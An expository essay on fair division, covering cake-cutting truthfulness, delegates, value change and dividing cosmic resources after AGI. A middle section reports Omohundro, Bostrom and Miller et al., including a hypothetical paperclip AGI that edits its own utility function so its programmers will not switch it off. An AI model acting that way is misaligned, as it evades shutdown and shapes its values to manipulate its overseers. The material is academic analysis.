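# Changing Values or Appointing Delegates to Win a Larger Share of Divided Resources

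## Dividing resources among parties with different values

Fair division is the study of how to share something among parties who want different things from it. Mathematicians have worked on it since the 1940s, usually under the name of cake cutting, and their methods apply to land, inheritances, divorce settlements and time on a shared computer. A division rule is a procedure that determines who gets what based on the parties' values, so a party can sometimes get more by having different values. It can either truly change what it wants or appoint a delegate, a person or program that acts on its behalf but has other values.

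Some standard problems in fair division concern land. Mossel and Tamuz (2010) retell one in *Truthful Fair Division*, about an Egyptian village whose fields gain or lose value with the height of the yearly Nile flood. The villagers want to give each of *k* residents a plot worth 1/*k* of the total at every flood level. Jerzy Neyman proved that this is possible if the number of levels is finite. Dubins and Spanier proved that when *k* parties divide land and at least two value it differently, some partition gives every party more than 1/*k* of the total by its own valuation.

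For example, suppose a herder and a forester inherit a meadow and a wood. The herder values the meadow at 30 and the wood at 10, while the forester values the meadow at 20 and the wood at 60. If they split each parcel in half, each heir gets half of what the whole estate is worth to them. If the herder takes the meadow and the forester takes the wood, each gets three quarters of that value.

### From farmland to galaxies

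Some writers on the long-term future expect the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might eventually bring the resources of other stars within reach, and someone would have to decide who gets them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes all the other accessible galaxies, and both get a future close to the best they could have hoped for. In *Moral Trade*, Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges after which both parties think the world is a better place.

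Such a bargain works because the parties want different things. One group may want rocky planets to live on, while another may want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some care about the solar system in particular, while others are indifferent to distance. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, describes a lasting arrangement in which nearby resources go to everyday human values and distant ones go to exotic values, and estimates its likelihood at about 5%. Parties that want the same resource have less to trade. Forethought gives the example of two people devoted to rival deities, who probably have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

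Parties can also do better by settling for a share than by fighting for everything. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a race to control the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild even if that means losing habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of racing is 50 for each. Because the ecologists care more about species diversity and large animals than about insects, the welfarists can remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and still leave the ecologists about 60 per cent satisfied. This compromise gives each side about 60 for certain.

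The gap is wider in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), where two great powers each face even odds of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them (logarithmic utility), the gamble is as good as 100 units for certain, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

It is very uncertain whether anyone will ever strike such deals. *On owning galaxies* mocks the idea that today's property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting an AI enforcer aboard every spacecraft that leaves the solar system, but treats how to allocate what the spacecraft reach as a very open question. *Carving up the future* offers a precedent for dividing territory hastily, recalling that Spain and Portugal partitioned the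 Americas without maps within 15 months of Columbus's return. Tomasik thinks the cosmos would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave, but doubts that complex AI systems could keep the same goals for the billions of years the bargain would have to last.

Expecting a division also affects what people do beforehand. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a published scenario in which people hold tradable claims to galaxies. It agrees with the scenario that people who expect shares to depend on bargaining power will compete for that power when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. If shares depend on values, parties have a similar reason to change their values.

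### Valuations and the three tests

A party's valuation assigns a number to each part of what the parties are dividing. Most of the theory assumes valuations are additive, meaning that two separate pieces together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. To the herder, half the meadow is worth 15 and the whole wood is worth 10, so together they are worth 25.

Assuming additivity excludes some values. The two great powers' values are not additive, because on their logarithmic scale going from 1 unit to 5,000 gains them about 92 per cent as much as going from 1 to 10,000. Tomasik describes the opposite case, an agent who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This agent values half of all the matter only a quarter as much as the whole, so it would rather gamble on getting everything than accept half.

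Normalising a valuation means rescaling it so that everything together is worth 1. The herder's 30 and 10 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the forester's 20 and 60 become 0.25 and 0.75. This removes the difference between their totals. The forester's was twice the herder's, which may have reflected a stronger desire or just a habit of using big numbers. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) normalises valuations, while *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong) does not.

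A division among *n* parties is proportional if each party receives at least 1/*n* of the total by its own valuation. With two parties, each must receive at least 0.5, so a herder needs more than half the meadow (0.375), and the whole meadow (0.75) is enough.

Envy-freeness asks for something else: no party may value another's share above its own. Suppose that the eldest of three heirs values her own share at 0.40 and her brothers' shares at 0.50 and 0.10. She has more than a third, so proportionality gives her no complaint, and she still envies one brother. With two parties and nothing thrown away the tests coincide, because a share worth at least half leaves at most half for the other side. (Throwing the whole cake away is also envy-free, as Chen and colleagues point out, though hardly proportional.)

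Truthfulness concerns incentives. A rule is truthful, or strategyproof, if no party can do better, by its own values, than by reporting them honestly, whatever the others report. Write $v_i$ for party *i*'s true valuation, $v'_i$ for any other valuation it might report, $v_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else, and $M_i$ for the share that the rule gives to *i*. The condition is

$$v_i\big(M_i(v_i, v_{-i})\big) \ge v_i\big(M_i(v'_i, v_{-i})\big)$$

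for every choice of these valuations. Note that the true $v_i$ measures both sides.

Cut-and-choose fails this test. One party cuts the cake into two pieces that it values equally, and the other takes the piece it prefers. In an example from Bei and colleagues, the cutter values all of the cake evenly and the chooser cares only about the leftmost quarter. An honest cutter divides the cake in the middle and gets 1/2. A cutter who knows the chooser's taste can cut at the quarter mark, as if the left quarter were worth as much as all the rest, and get 3/4. This is risky because a cutter who has misread the chooser may be left with only the quarter. Some earlier writers called cut-and-choose strategyproof because no lie is guaranteed to help. Chen and colleagues call this "weak truthfulness" and reserve "truthfulness" for the stricter condition, which is the one that matters here.

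Truthful rules are easy to find if they have to meet few other requirements. Splitting every parcel evenly is truthful because the reports have no effect, but it leaves the herder and the forester with 0.5 each when both could have had 0.75. It also works only if everyone agrees where the parcels begin and end. In cake cutting, a party can also misreport the boundaries between the parts it likes more and the parts it likes less. In *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, Bu, Song and Tao (2021) proved that no deterministic rule for this setting is both truthful and proportional, even for two parties.

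### Lying, changing and delegating

The cutter profited from where the cake was cut, and a false report is only one way to get that cut. Suppose the chooser has slightly broader tastes, with 0.6 of its value in the left quarter of the cake and 0.4 spread evenly over the rest, while the cutter still values all of the cake equally.

As before, the cutter can lie about its values, but the lie fails if the rule can verify what the parties really want. The cutter can instead change its values so that it cares about the left quarter as much as about everything else. It then follows the protocol exactly, and inspecting its mind would reveal nothing false. The remaining option is for the cutter to keep its own values and appoint a delegate who sincerely holds values that would win a larger share. Checking the delegate's honesty does not help, because the delegate is honest. An objector would have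 to argue that the rule should have consulted the principal, the party that sent the delegate.

In each case, the cut falls at the quarter mark, the chooser takes the left piece, worth 0.6 to it, and the cutter's side gets the other three quarters. After an honest cut down the middle, the chooser would have had the left half, worth about 0.73. The cutter's gain therefore leaves the chooser worse off, but the division is still proportional and envy-free by the valuations the rule received. As Bu and colleagues explain, a rule has to be fair by the valuations that parties report, whereas truthfulness compares outcomes by the valuations they truly hold. Once a party's values have really changed, its reported and true valuations are the same, so a fairness check has no discrepancy to detect.

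Lying about values, changing them and appointing a delegate have different consequences after the resources are divided. A party that lied can drop the pretence. A party that changed its values will use its share to pursue the new ones. A party that appointed a delegate keeps its own values, but it has to get the resources from a delegate that may not share them.

The line between misreporting one's values and actually changing them can blur over time. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation. Over generations, outward conformity became conviction, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Few people today can choose their values as they would choose a negotiating position. Forethought expects technology to loosen this constraint, because some people may upload their minds and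 modify themselves, and AI delegates may do much of the bargaining.

### By whose values?

If a party actually changes its values instead of lying about them, the result can be measured by two sets of values, the original and the new, rather than one.

Sometimes a party that changes its values does better by both its original and its new values. By its original values, the cutter that changed got a piece worth 3/4 instead of 1/2. By its new values, that piece is worth 1/2, while the piece it would have got without changing (the right half of the cake) is worth 1/3.

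A herder's original and new values can disagree about whether a change in values helped. Suppose a second herder replaces the forester, both herders care only about the meadow, and the rule splits each parcel among those who want it. Each herder gets half the meadow, worth 0.5. If one of them then comes to care only about the wood, it receives the entire wood and loses its half of the meadow. By its new values, the wood is worth 1 and the lost half meadow is worth 0. By its original values, it has fallen from 0.5 to 0. The 0.5 before the change and the 1 after it are on different scales, each normalised to its own total, so comparing them does not show that the herder's satisfaction doubled.

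Unlike a slice of cake, a galaxy may be worth more or less to someone depending on what its owner does with it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical society of a million people who each own one galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to something that everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Suppose one of them could win a second galaxy by coming to care only about the shared good. By her original values, she would go from one galaxy worth 1,000 to two galaxies worth 2 in total, losing nearly all the value despite doubling her share.

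An agent deciding whether to change its values has to use the values it already has, so its original values are the default measure of a gain. The new values matter most to someone who judges the division later, when only the changed party is left to consult.

### What to check, and in what order

When designing or judging a division, it helps to consider the agent before the rule. An agent whose original values would lose from the change, like the galaxy owner, has no reason to make it, even if the rule would give it more. If the agent would want to change, the next question is whether the rule rewards the change. Truthful rules do not, as long as the rivals' values stay the same, but rules that add up satisfaction may, and so may markets that give everyone the same budget.

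A party that gains by changing its values or appointing delegates while its rivals do nothing can lose once they do the same. How rivals react depends on whether they can see the change and believe that it will last. Over longer periods, success may also determine which values survive among the claimants. These effects matter when choosing a defence against such tactics. One could check values, refuse to reward tastes that a party cultivated on purpose, or give out equal entitlements (the shares that parties may claim before any trading) regardless of values. But under equal entitlements, a claimant who can increase the number of parties counted on its side can still win a larger share.

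## When an agent gains by giving up some of its own values

An agent that could edit its own goals would usually have good reason not to. It would judge any proposed edit by its current goals, and a future self with different goals would probably do badly by that standard. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will therefore protect their utility functions, which score every outcome by how much the agent wants it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. The agent then works against everything it used to care about.

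In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Agents revise their intermediate goals all the time. For example, a herder who wants an income can switch from sheep to goats without changing their final goal. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program can copy itself or move to other hardware, so losing one copy may matter little if something with the same goals carries on.

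Omohundro allows a few exceptions. Two obscure ones involve a utility function that refers to itself and one so large that the agent saves resources by deleting the parts it never expects to use. The exception relevant to dividing resources comes from game theory, and Omohundro credits it to Carl Shulman. Suppose an agent fears an attack. Retaliating would use up resources and undo none of the damage, so an attacker who knows the agent's goals expects no retaliation. The agent then adds a desire for retribution to its utility function, even if acting on it would leave the agent worse off, and shows the attacker the result. If the attacker believes what it sees, it stays away, and the agent is better off by its original goals.

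An agent that keeps its old goals and resolves to retaliate would deter an attacker who judges it by its behaviour, but not one who can read its goals. That attacker would see that the agent will have no reason to keep its resolution once the damage is done.

A party that adopts a desire for retribution to deter attacks loses nothing if nobody attacks, because it never acts on that desire. But if it changes its values to win a larger share of something, it will act on the new values whenever it uses that share.

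### When other agents can read the goals

The fullest account of this kind of self-editing comes from an economist, a computer scientist and a mathematician. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
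2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The first condition determines whether an agent gains by giving up some of its values. The other two explain how that can happen, even though giving up a goal is usually a poor way to achieve it.

The main example is an AGI that wants only paperclips. Its programmers are likely to turn it off once they see that its interests clash with theirs. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise after the danger had passed, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires, and later to give one third each to paperclips, the programmers and humanity. It expects these changes to produce more paperclips, because its programmers would otherwise probably turn it off.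 Because its values have changed, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes strong enough to do so.

How much an agent gives up depends on how many other agents there are and how powerful they are. An AGI far more powerful than anyone else keeps its goals because it has nobody to win over. If a few others are strong enough to matter, it will probably change some of its goals. If it is one of many equals and falling slightly behind means death, Miller and colleagues expect it to replace almost all its original goals with whatever makes its peers treat it well. That last prediction also assumes that the agents fail to agree on a limit to these changes, even though they would all prefer to keep more of their original goals.

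Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The weak reading of the thesis is that each combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, and the strong reading, the only one they challenge, is that each combination is possible in every environment. A more intelligent agent will tend to understand game theory better and find more changes to its own values that benefit it, so its goals come to depend on its intelligence. Among powerful peers, a very intelligent agent that wanted only paperclips would soon change its goals.

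This seems to count against the strong reading, though it is less clear that Bostrom ever held it. He was describing which agents are logically possible, and he allowed for cases such as an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent. In the same paper, he listed reasons for an agent to change its final goals, including the wish to look like a trustworthy partner. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that wants paperclips and hates the idea of editing itself. Such an agent could keep both attitudes among a few strong peers and accept worse deals.

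Someone designing a division faces a problem even without deciding whether the thesis is true. If the claimants can change their own values and the division rule responds to those values, then the values they bring to the division depend partly on the rule.

### Binding oneself

The idea that an agent can gain by restricting itself is much older than the idea of editable minds. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) treated bargaining as a matter of tactics, in which each side watches the other and considers what expectations its own actions will create. He later wrote a short retrospective on his book *The Strategy of Conflict* and titled it *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*.

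An online review, *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, collects examples from the book. A firm can hand its unpaid debts to a professional collecting agency so that the debtors can't plead with the firm or threaten it. A severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim, because a blackmailer who expects no payment has no reason to start. Neither the firm nor the victim has changed its values, since the firm wants its money as much as before and the victim has only added a penalty for paying.

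In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) describes a man who binds himself by altering his own mind, in a case he names after Schelling. A robber threatens to kill the man's children one by one unless he unlocks his safe. Giving in is also dangerous, since the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats no longer work on him and that he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. Until the drug wears off, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

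Parfit used the case against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. On that view, burning the manuscripts is rational. Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational but burning the manuscripts was not, especially if the robber had watched the man take the drug and needed no further proof. Gauthier agreed that taking the drug was rational, and an agent considering whether to change its values faces that same decision. The two philosophers disagreed about how to judge what the agent does afterwards.

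The man in Parfit's example also gets his sanity back. If the change had been permanent, he would have saved his gold but had different plans for it.

### How much an agent can afford to give up

Suppose an agent would receive a share *s* of the resources if it kept its values, and a larger share *s′* if it changed them. After the change, it devotes a fraction *w* of what it has to its old goal and the rest to new ones. By its original values, staying the same is worth *s* and changing is worth *w* times *s′*. The change pays only if

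$$w\,s' > s$$

If changing its values would win the agent half of everything and it would keep half its weight on the old goal, the old goal gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is more than an original share of 0.2 but less than one of 0.3. For the old goal to gain, the weight the agent keeps on it must exceed the original share divided by *s′*, the share the agent would win by changing. That means more than 0.4 in the first case and more than 0.6 in the second.

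The test also implies that parties with small original shares have the most to gain. Nobody can receive more than everything, so a party can gain only if *w* exceeds *s*. A party that has half of the resources therefore can't gain by giving up half its values, but one that could go from 1 per cent to 5 per cent can give up almost four fifths of its values and still gain. This makes value change more tempting in a division with many small claimants than in one between two large ones. In the extreme case, if the programmers would certainly have turned the paperclip maximiser off, its original share was zero, and keeping any weight on paperclips was an improvement.

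The galaxy owner from the previous section fails by a wide margin because, by her original values, the two galaxies she would end up with are worth only 0.002 times as much as the one she started with.

The fraction of resources that ends up serving the old goal, *w*, can differ from the weight that the new utility function gives that goal. Suppose an agent whose old goal was making paperclips now values each paperclip at 0.4 and each thumbtack at 0.6, and both take the same resources to make. It makes only thumbtacks, so its *w* is zero. If it instead maximizes 0.4 times the logarithm of its paperclips plus 0.6 times the logarithm of its thumbtacks, it spends 40 per cent of its resources on paperclips. The same distinction matters when AIs combine their goals. A commenter on the forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* suggests that two AIs could merge by taking a weighted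 sum of their utility functions, with weights that they bargain over. If both functions are linear and both goals take the same resources to serve, the merged AI would devote everything to the goal with the larger weight.

Sometimes one use of a resource serves both goals. A herder who comes to love wildflowers can graze a meadow lightly and still get most of what they originally wanted from the land, so *w* stays close to 1.

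### Hired delegates and changed owners

A delegate can hand the share it wins back to the principal. Suppose the same half of the resources goes to a delegate who keeps a tenth of it as a fee. The principal receives 0.45 and spends all of it on its original goal. This is better than the 0.2 it would get by changing its values and the 0.3 it would get by keeping them and sending no delegate, so a principal that would rightly refuse to change its own values may still gain by appointing a delegate.

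If an agent wins a larger share by changing its own values, its earlier self is no longer there to receive that share. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child without particularly valuing that future child, or even liking children, while predicting that they will come to love it for its own sake. Once they do, they spend their time and money according to their new values.

The distinction depends on who controls the resources afterwards. A collection agency passes on the money it recovers, but a delegate that sincerely wants wilderness and takes possession of the land it wins will probably keep it wild. The principal then benefits only as far as wild land serves its own goal, just as if it had changed its own values. A rule that gives each share to the holder of the values it counted would therefore treat delegates and changed owners alike. Delegation would become less attractive,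 but it would still benefit the principal whenever *w* times *s′* exceeded *s*.

### Reasons to refuse a change that pays

The gain from 0.2 to 0.25 is small, and the test so far has assumed that the new goals don't harm the old one. An animal welfarist that agrees to spend half its resources on wild ecosystems may create some of the suffering it wanted to prevent. If each unit spent on the new goal undoes a fifth of what a unit spent on the old one achieves, the welfarist loses 0.05 and is back at 0.2.

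The edit may also go wrong. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that an agent cannot fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself, including its own successor. On this view, it should be as wary of a proposed edit as of a deal with a stranger. One reply in the discussion is that an agent can build its successor in a test environment and examine it from the inside, which it could rarely do with a rival. That should help, but it would probably not remove all doubt. If the old goal has a one-in-five chance of being lost entirely, the expected value of the change falls from 0.25 to 0.2, which eliminates the gain.

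Even a successful change of values can harm an agent later if circumstances change. In another of Parfit's cases, two people share a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The victim makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which is a reasonable way to stay free. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. In one version, a rescue party has just landed, and the victim would soon be free if he handed the coconut over. He ignores the threat and both die. An agent that expects resources to be divided again under different rules has a similar reason to hesitate before changing its values. It might prefer a temporary change, but others may then suspect a hidden mechanism for switching back.

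Miller and colleagues describe how a series of value changes can end badly for an agent even though each change benefits it at the time. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By the allies' current values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants a universe without paperclips. It could have guarded against this by including in its first edit a rule to refuse any later edit that its original values would reject, although in this case refusing would have meant war.

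Some agents would refuse to change their values however large a share they were offered. Bostrom points out that an agent can have final goals about its own goals, such as becoming someone moved by compassion. A believer may likewise want to stay faithful for its own sake, and count losing her faith as a harm in itself, apart from whatever the faith would have achieved with the resources. If that harm outweighs everything a larger share could do for the faith, she has no reason to convert under any division rule.

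## Truthful division rules when rivals keep their values

An agent that is willing to change its values still needs a rule that rewards the change. Truthful rules do not, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose party *i* starts with the valuation $v_i$, comes to hold the valuation $v'_i$, and reports it honestly. It then receives the share $M_i(v'_i, v_{-i})$. It would have received exactly the same share by keeping its values and falsely reporting $v'_i$. Under a truthful rule no false report beats an honest one, so

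$$v_i\big(M_i(v'_i, v_{-i})\big) \le v_i\big(M_i(v_i, v_{-i})\big)$$

The left side is what the party's share is worth if it changes its values, and the right side is what its share is worth if it keeps them, both measured by its original values. The inequality also applies to a principal who holds $v_i$ and sends a delegate who holds $v'_i$. Because the rule is truthful, the delegate has no reason to lie, and its honest report gets the same share the principal would have gotten by falsely reporting $v'_i$.

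This is a generous estimate of what a change can achieve because it counts the whole share towards the original goal. An owner whose values have changed usually spends part of its share on something else, and a delegate may keep a fee.

Conversely, if a rule is not truthful, some party can gain by lying in some situation. That party can gain just as much by appointing a delegate who sincerely holds the values the party would falsely report, provided the delegate hands over everything the delegate wins. So every theorem about which rules can be truthful is also a theorem about which rules prevent parties from gaining by appointing such delegates.

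### A rule for all-or-nothing tastes

Chen and colleagues designed a truthful rule for parties who each want certain parts of the cake, value every bit of those parts equally, and place no value on the rest. For example, someone sharing a backup server may value equally all the hours when her own computer is idle and have no use for the others.

With two parties, the rule discards what neither wants and gives each party whatever it alone wants. It then divides the overlap to make the two shares as close in total length as possible. Suppose A values the whole cake evenly and B wants only the left half. A gets the right half because only A wants it, and B gets the entire left half because that makes the shares equal in length. A's share is worth 0.5 to A, and B has everything it wants.

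No change of values gets A more than 0.5. If A comes to want only the right half, it still gets the right half. If it comes to want only the left half, it splits that half with B and gets a quarter of the cake. If it stops wanting only the last quarter, the parties want three quarters of the cake between them, and each gets three eighths. A then gains an eighth of the cake from B but loses a quarter that B did not want.

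The same exchange rate applies in general. Let *a* be the length that only A wants, *b* the length that only B wants, and *c* the length that both want. As long as the answer lies between 0 and *c*, A's part of the overlap is

$$\frac{c - a + b}{2}$$

If A reduces *a* by some amount, it gains only half that amount from the overlap. Against a rival who wants only the leftmost quarter, A gets the other 3/4 without lying or changing its values, whereas a cutter under cut-and-choose would have to do one or the other to get that much.

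With more parties, the rule finds the group whose wanted parts together cover the least cake per member. It divides that cake equally among the members, giving each only parts they want, and then repeats the process with the remaining parties and cake. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, three parties want the leftmost 0.1, 0.39 and 0.6 of the cake. The first party gets 0.1, and the other two get 0.25 each. If the first party comes to want the leftmost 0.2 instead, the shares become 0.195, 0.195 and 0.21.

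The narrow party has nearly doubled its cake at its rivals' expense. By its original values it has gained nothing, since it already had all it wanted. A truthful rule therefore removes one motive for changing values, but it doesn't protect rivals from someone who changes for another reason. (If the narrow party could sell its extra cake, the extra would have been worth something to it from the start, and an all-or-nothing valuation would have misdescribed it.)

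Discarding unwanted cake matters because a party can gain by changing its values if the rule allocates that cake in the wrong way. Suppose the rule splits the unwanted cake evenly, giving the left part to A, and suppose A wants the leftmost 0.6 of the whole cake while B wants the leftmost 0.2. With its original values, A gets 2/3 of what it wants. If A changes to wanting only the leftmost 0.2, it gets half of that stretch plus the stretch from 0.2 to 0.6, which neither party now wants. A then has 5/6 of what it originally wanted. Bei and colleagues later found a truthful and envy-free rule for the same kind of tastes that gives away all the cake, so the problem lies with this way of allocating the leftovers.

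### Drawing lots

Mossel and Tamuz avoid the restriction to simple tastes by using a lottery. Each of *k* parties declares a valuation. The rule cuts the cake into *k* slices so that every party, going by its declaration, values every slice at exactly 1/*k*, and then hands the slices out at random. Neyman's theorem about the Nile fields guarantees that such a cut exists. By its original values, a party expects to receive

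$$\frac{1}{k}v_i(C_1) + \dots + \frac{1}{k}v_i(C_k) = \frac{1}{k}$$

where $C_1, \dots, C_k$ are the slices. Declaring different values may change where the cuts fall, but the slices still add up to the whole cake and the party is equally likely to get any of them.

Changing values does bring risk. The herder values the meadow at 0.75 and the wood at 0.25, and the forester values them the other way round, so each slice has to contain half the meadow and half the wood, and the herder gets 0.5 for certain. If the herder adopts the forester's tastes, the rule could make one slice out of two thirds of the wood and the other out of everything else. By the herder's original values, those slices are worth about 0.17 and 0.83, which still average 0.5. Tomasik's agent, who valued half of all matter at only a quarter of the whole, might welcome that gamble. The guarantee fails for such an agent because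 the proof assumes that a party cares only about the average.

Without the lottery, a rule that cuts the cake this way can reward a party for changing its values. Chen and colleagues consider a rule that marks every point where a section wanted by either party begins or ends, and always gives party 1 the left half of each stretch between marks. If party 1 wants only the left half of the cake and party 2 wants all of it, party 1 gets the first and third quarters but wants only the first. If party 1 comes to want the whole cake, the middle mark disappears and party 1 gets the entire left half, which is everything it originally wanted.

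The lottery, like splitting every parcel evenly, misses the gains from different tastes. Mossel and Tamuz partly fix this with a second lottery, which draws a random division. The division stands if every party's slice is worth more than 1/*k* by its own declared valuation. Otherwise, the parties get equal slices. A party that has changed its values may block a division it would originally have liked, or accept one worth less than 1/*k* to it by its original values, so it can't expect to gain from the change. When at least two valuations differ, everyone's expected share exceeds 1/*k*, although the excess may be tiny if good divisions rarely come up.

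They also showed why this requires a lottery. Suppose a rule without one gives everyone exactly 1/*k* when all valuations agree and more than 1/*k* otherwise. A party that cares only about the slice it would get if it agreed with everyone else can get that whole slice by adopting the common valuation. For the party to do as well by keeping its own valuation, the rule would have to give it the same slice anyway. But the other *k* − 1 parties value the remainder at exactly (*k* − 1)/*k*, so they can't all get more than 1/*k*.

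### What the proof assumes

The proof holds the rivals' values fixed, lets only one party act, and measures the result by that party's original values. The rivals' values can be anything, including values they adopted strategically long ago, as long as they don't depend on the party's own change. Suppose two parties both want the whole cake, and the rule of Chen and colleagues gives each half. The first party then comes to want only the left three quarters. If the second party's values stay the same, both still get half. If the second party responds by wanting only the right quarter, the first party gets three quarters.

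Two bidders in a truthful auction can gain by acting together if one changes its values and the other pays it for doing so. Suppose two bakers bid for a market stall, and the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. This auction is truthful because a baker's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. The stall is worth 10 to the large baker and 8 to the small one, so the large baker pays 8 and is 2 ahead. If the small baker comes to value the stall at only 1, the price falls to 1 at the seller's expense. The small baker gains nothing from this change alone, but the large baker can pay it 3 for changing and still be 6 ahead.

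Economists have also studied parties that change what something is worth to them before an auction, usually by investing. In *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015) considered rules that always produce an efficient outcome given the parties' values. They proved that such a rule leads parties to invest efficiently beforehand if and only if it is truthful. If such a rule is only approximately truthful, the investments are approximately efficient.

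Suppose the large baker can spend 3 on an oven that raises the stall's value to that baker to 15. It still pays 8 for the stall, so its profit rises from 2 to 4. This increase of 2 equals what the oven adds to the total value after its cost. If the small baker could spend 3 to raise its value from 8 to 12, it would win the stall, pay 10 and lose 1 overall. It is right not to invest, because the total after costs would fall from 10 to 9.

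This research uses the new value to judge the result, because the oven really does earn more money. A change of taste doesn't affect the stall's earnings. If the small baker comes to crave the stall and values it at 12, it wins the stall for 10, which is a gain of 2 by its new values but a loss of 2 by its original values, under which the stall is worth 8. The bids and the price would be the same if the extra value came from an oven, so the auction can't distinguish the two cases.

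Two further conditions have to hold. First, the rule has to be able to handle the party's new values, and the rule of Chen and colleagues can't handle a party that comes to like one part of the cake twice as much as another. Second, the parties have to report honestly when honesty is their best policy, which software agents that learn by trial and error may fail to do.

### Why fair and truthful rules are rare

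Most people like some things more than others, and for such graded tastes no rule fully replaces that of Chen and colleagues. Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule for cutting a cake is both truthful and proportional, even for two parties who each value every part of the cake, and even if the rule may throw parts away.

To follow the proof, suppose a brother and a sister are dividing a strip of land made up of four quarters. Assume that a truthful and proportional rule exists and gives him the left half and her the right half when both value every part of the land equally. (The argument is the same if each half consists of pieces scattered along the strip.) The table shows what the rule must then do as their tastes vary.

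| The brother values | The sister values | The rule must give |
|---|---|---|
| all the land equally | all the land equally | him the left half, her the right half |
| all the land equally | almost only the right half | him the left half, her the right half |
| the right half twice as much as the left | almost only the right half | each of them a quarter from each half: say quarters 1 and 3 to him, 2 and 4 to her |
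| almost only quarter 1, with quarter 3 far behind | almost only the right half | him quarters 1 and 3, her quarters 2 and 4 |
| all the land equally | quarters 1, 3 and 4 about equally, and quarter 2 hardly at all | him the left half, her the right half |
| almost only quarter 1, with quarter 3 far behind | quarters 1, 3 and 4 about equally, and quarter 2 hardly at all | no division works |

Each outcome follows from combining the two requirements. For example, a sister who cares almost only about the right half could get all of it by acting as if she valued all the land equally, so a truthful rule must give her that half when she is honest. If her brother values all the land equally, the rule can't give her any more, because he needs half of the land.

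The contradiction comes when he cares almost only about quarter 1 and she cares about quarters 1, 3 and 4. He could get the whole left half by pretending to value all the land equally, so the rule must give him nearly all of quarter 1. She can't receive much more than half of the right half. If she did, a sister who cared almost only about the right half would claim the same values, since she would get only half of it by being honest. The sister who values three quarters therefore gets about one of them, but she needs one and a half. The missing land would have to come from quarter 1, nearly all of which must go to her brother.

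Whenever a party in this argument imitates other values, it could instead send a delegate who sincerely holds them. So any deterministic rule that guarantees two parties half the cake each will, for some pair of tastes, reward one of them for sending a delegate with different values.

Bu and colleagues extended the impossibility result to rules that guarantee only 97.4 per cent of a proportional share, or about 0.487 of the cake with two parties. They left open whether a truthful rule could guarantee a smaller share, such as 0.45. They also found that a truthful and envy-free rule exists when everyone's values rise, or everyone's fall, from one end of the cake to the other, as with advertising slots down a web page. However, both parties may prefer a different division to the one it produces.

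Wanting to avoid waste makes things harder. Menon and Larson (2017), in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, studied rules that never give a piece to someone who doesn't want it when someone else does. Let *g* be the most that any party could gain from a false report, and *s* the furthest that any party's share could fall below 1/*n*, both as fractions of the cake's value. They proved that for graded tastes

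$$3g + s \ge \frac{1}{n}$$

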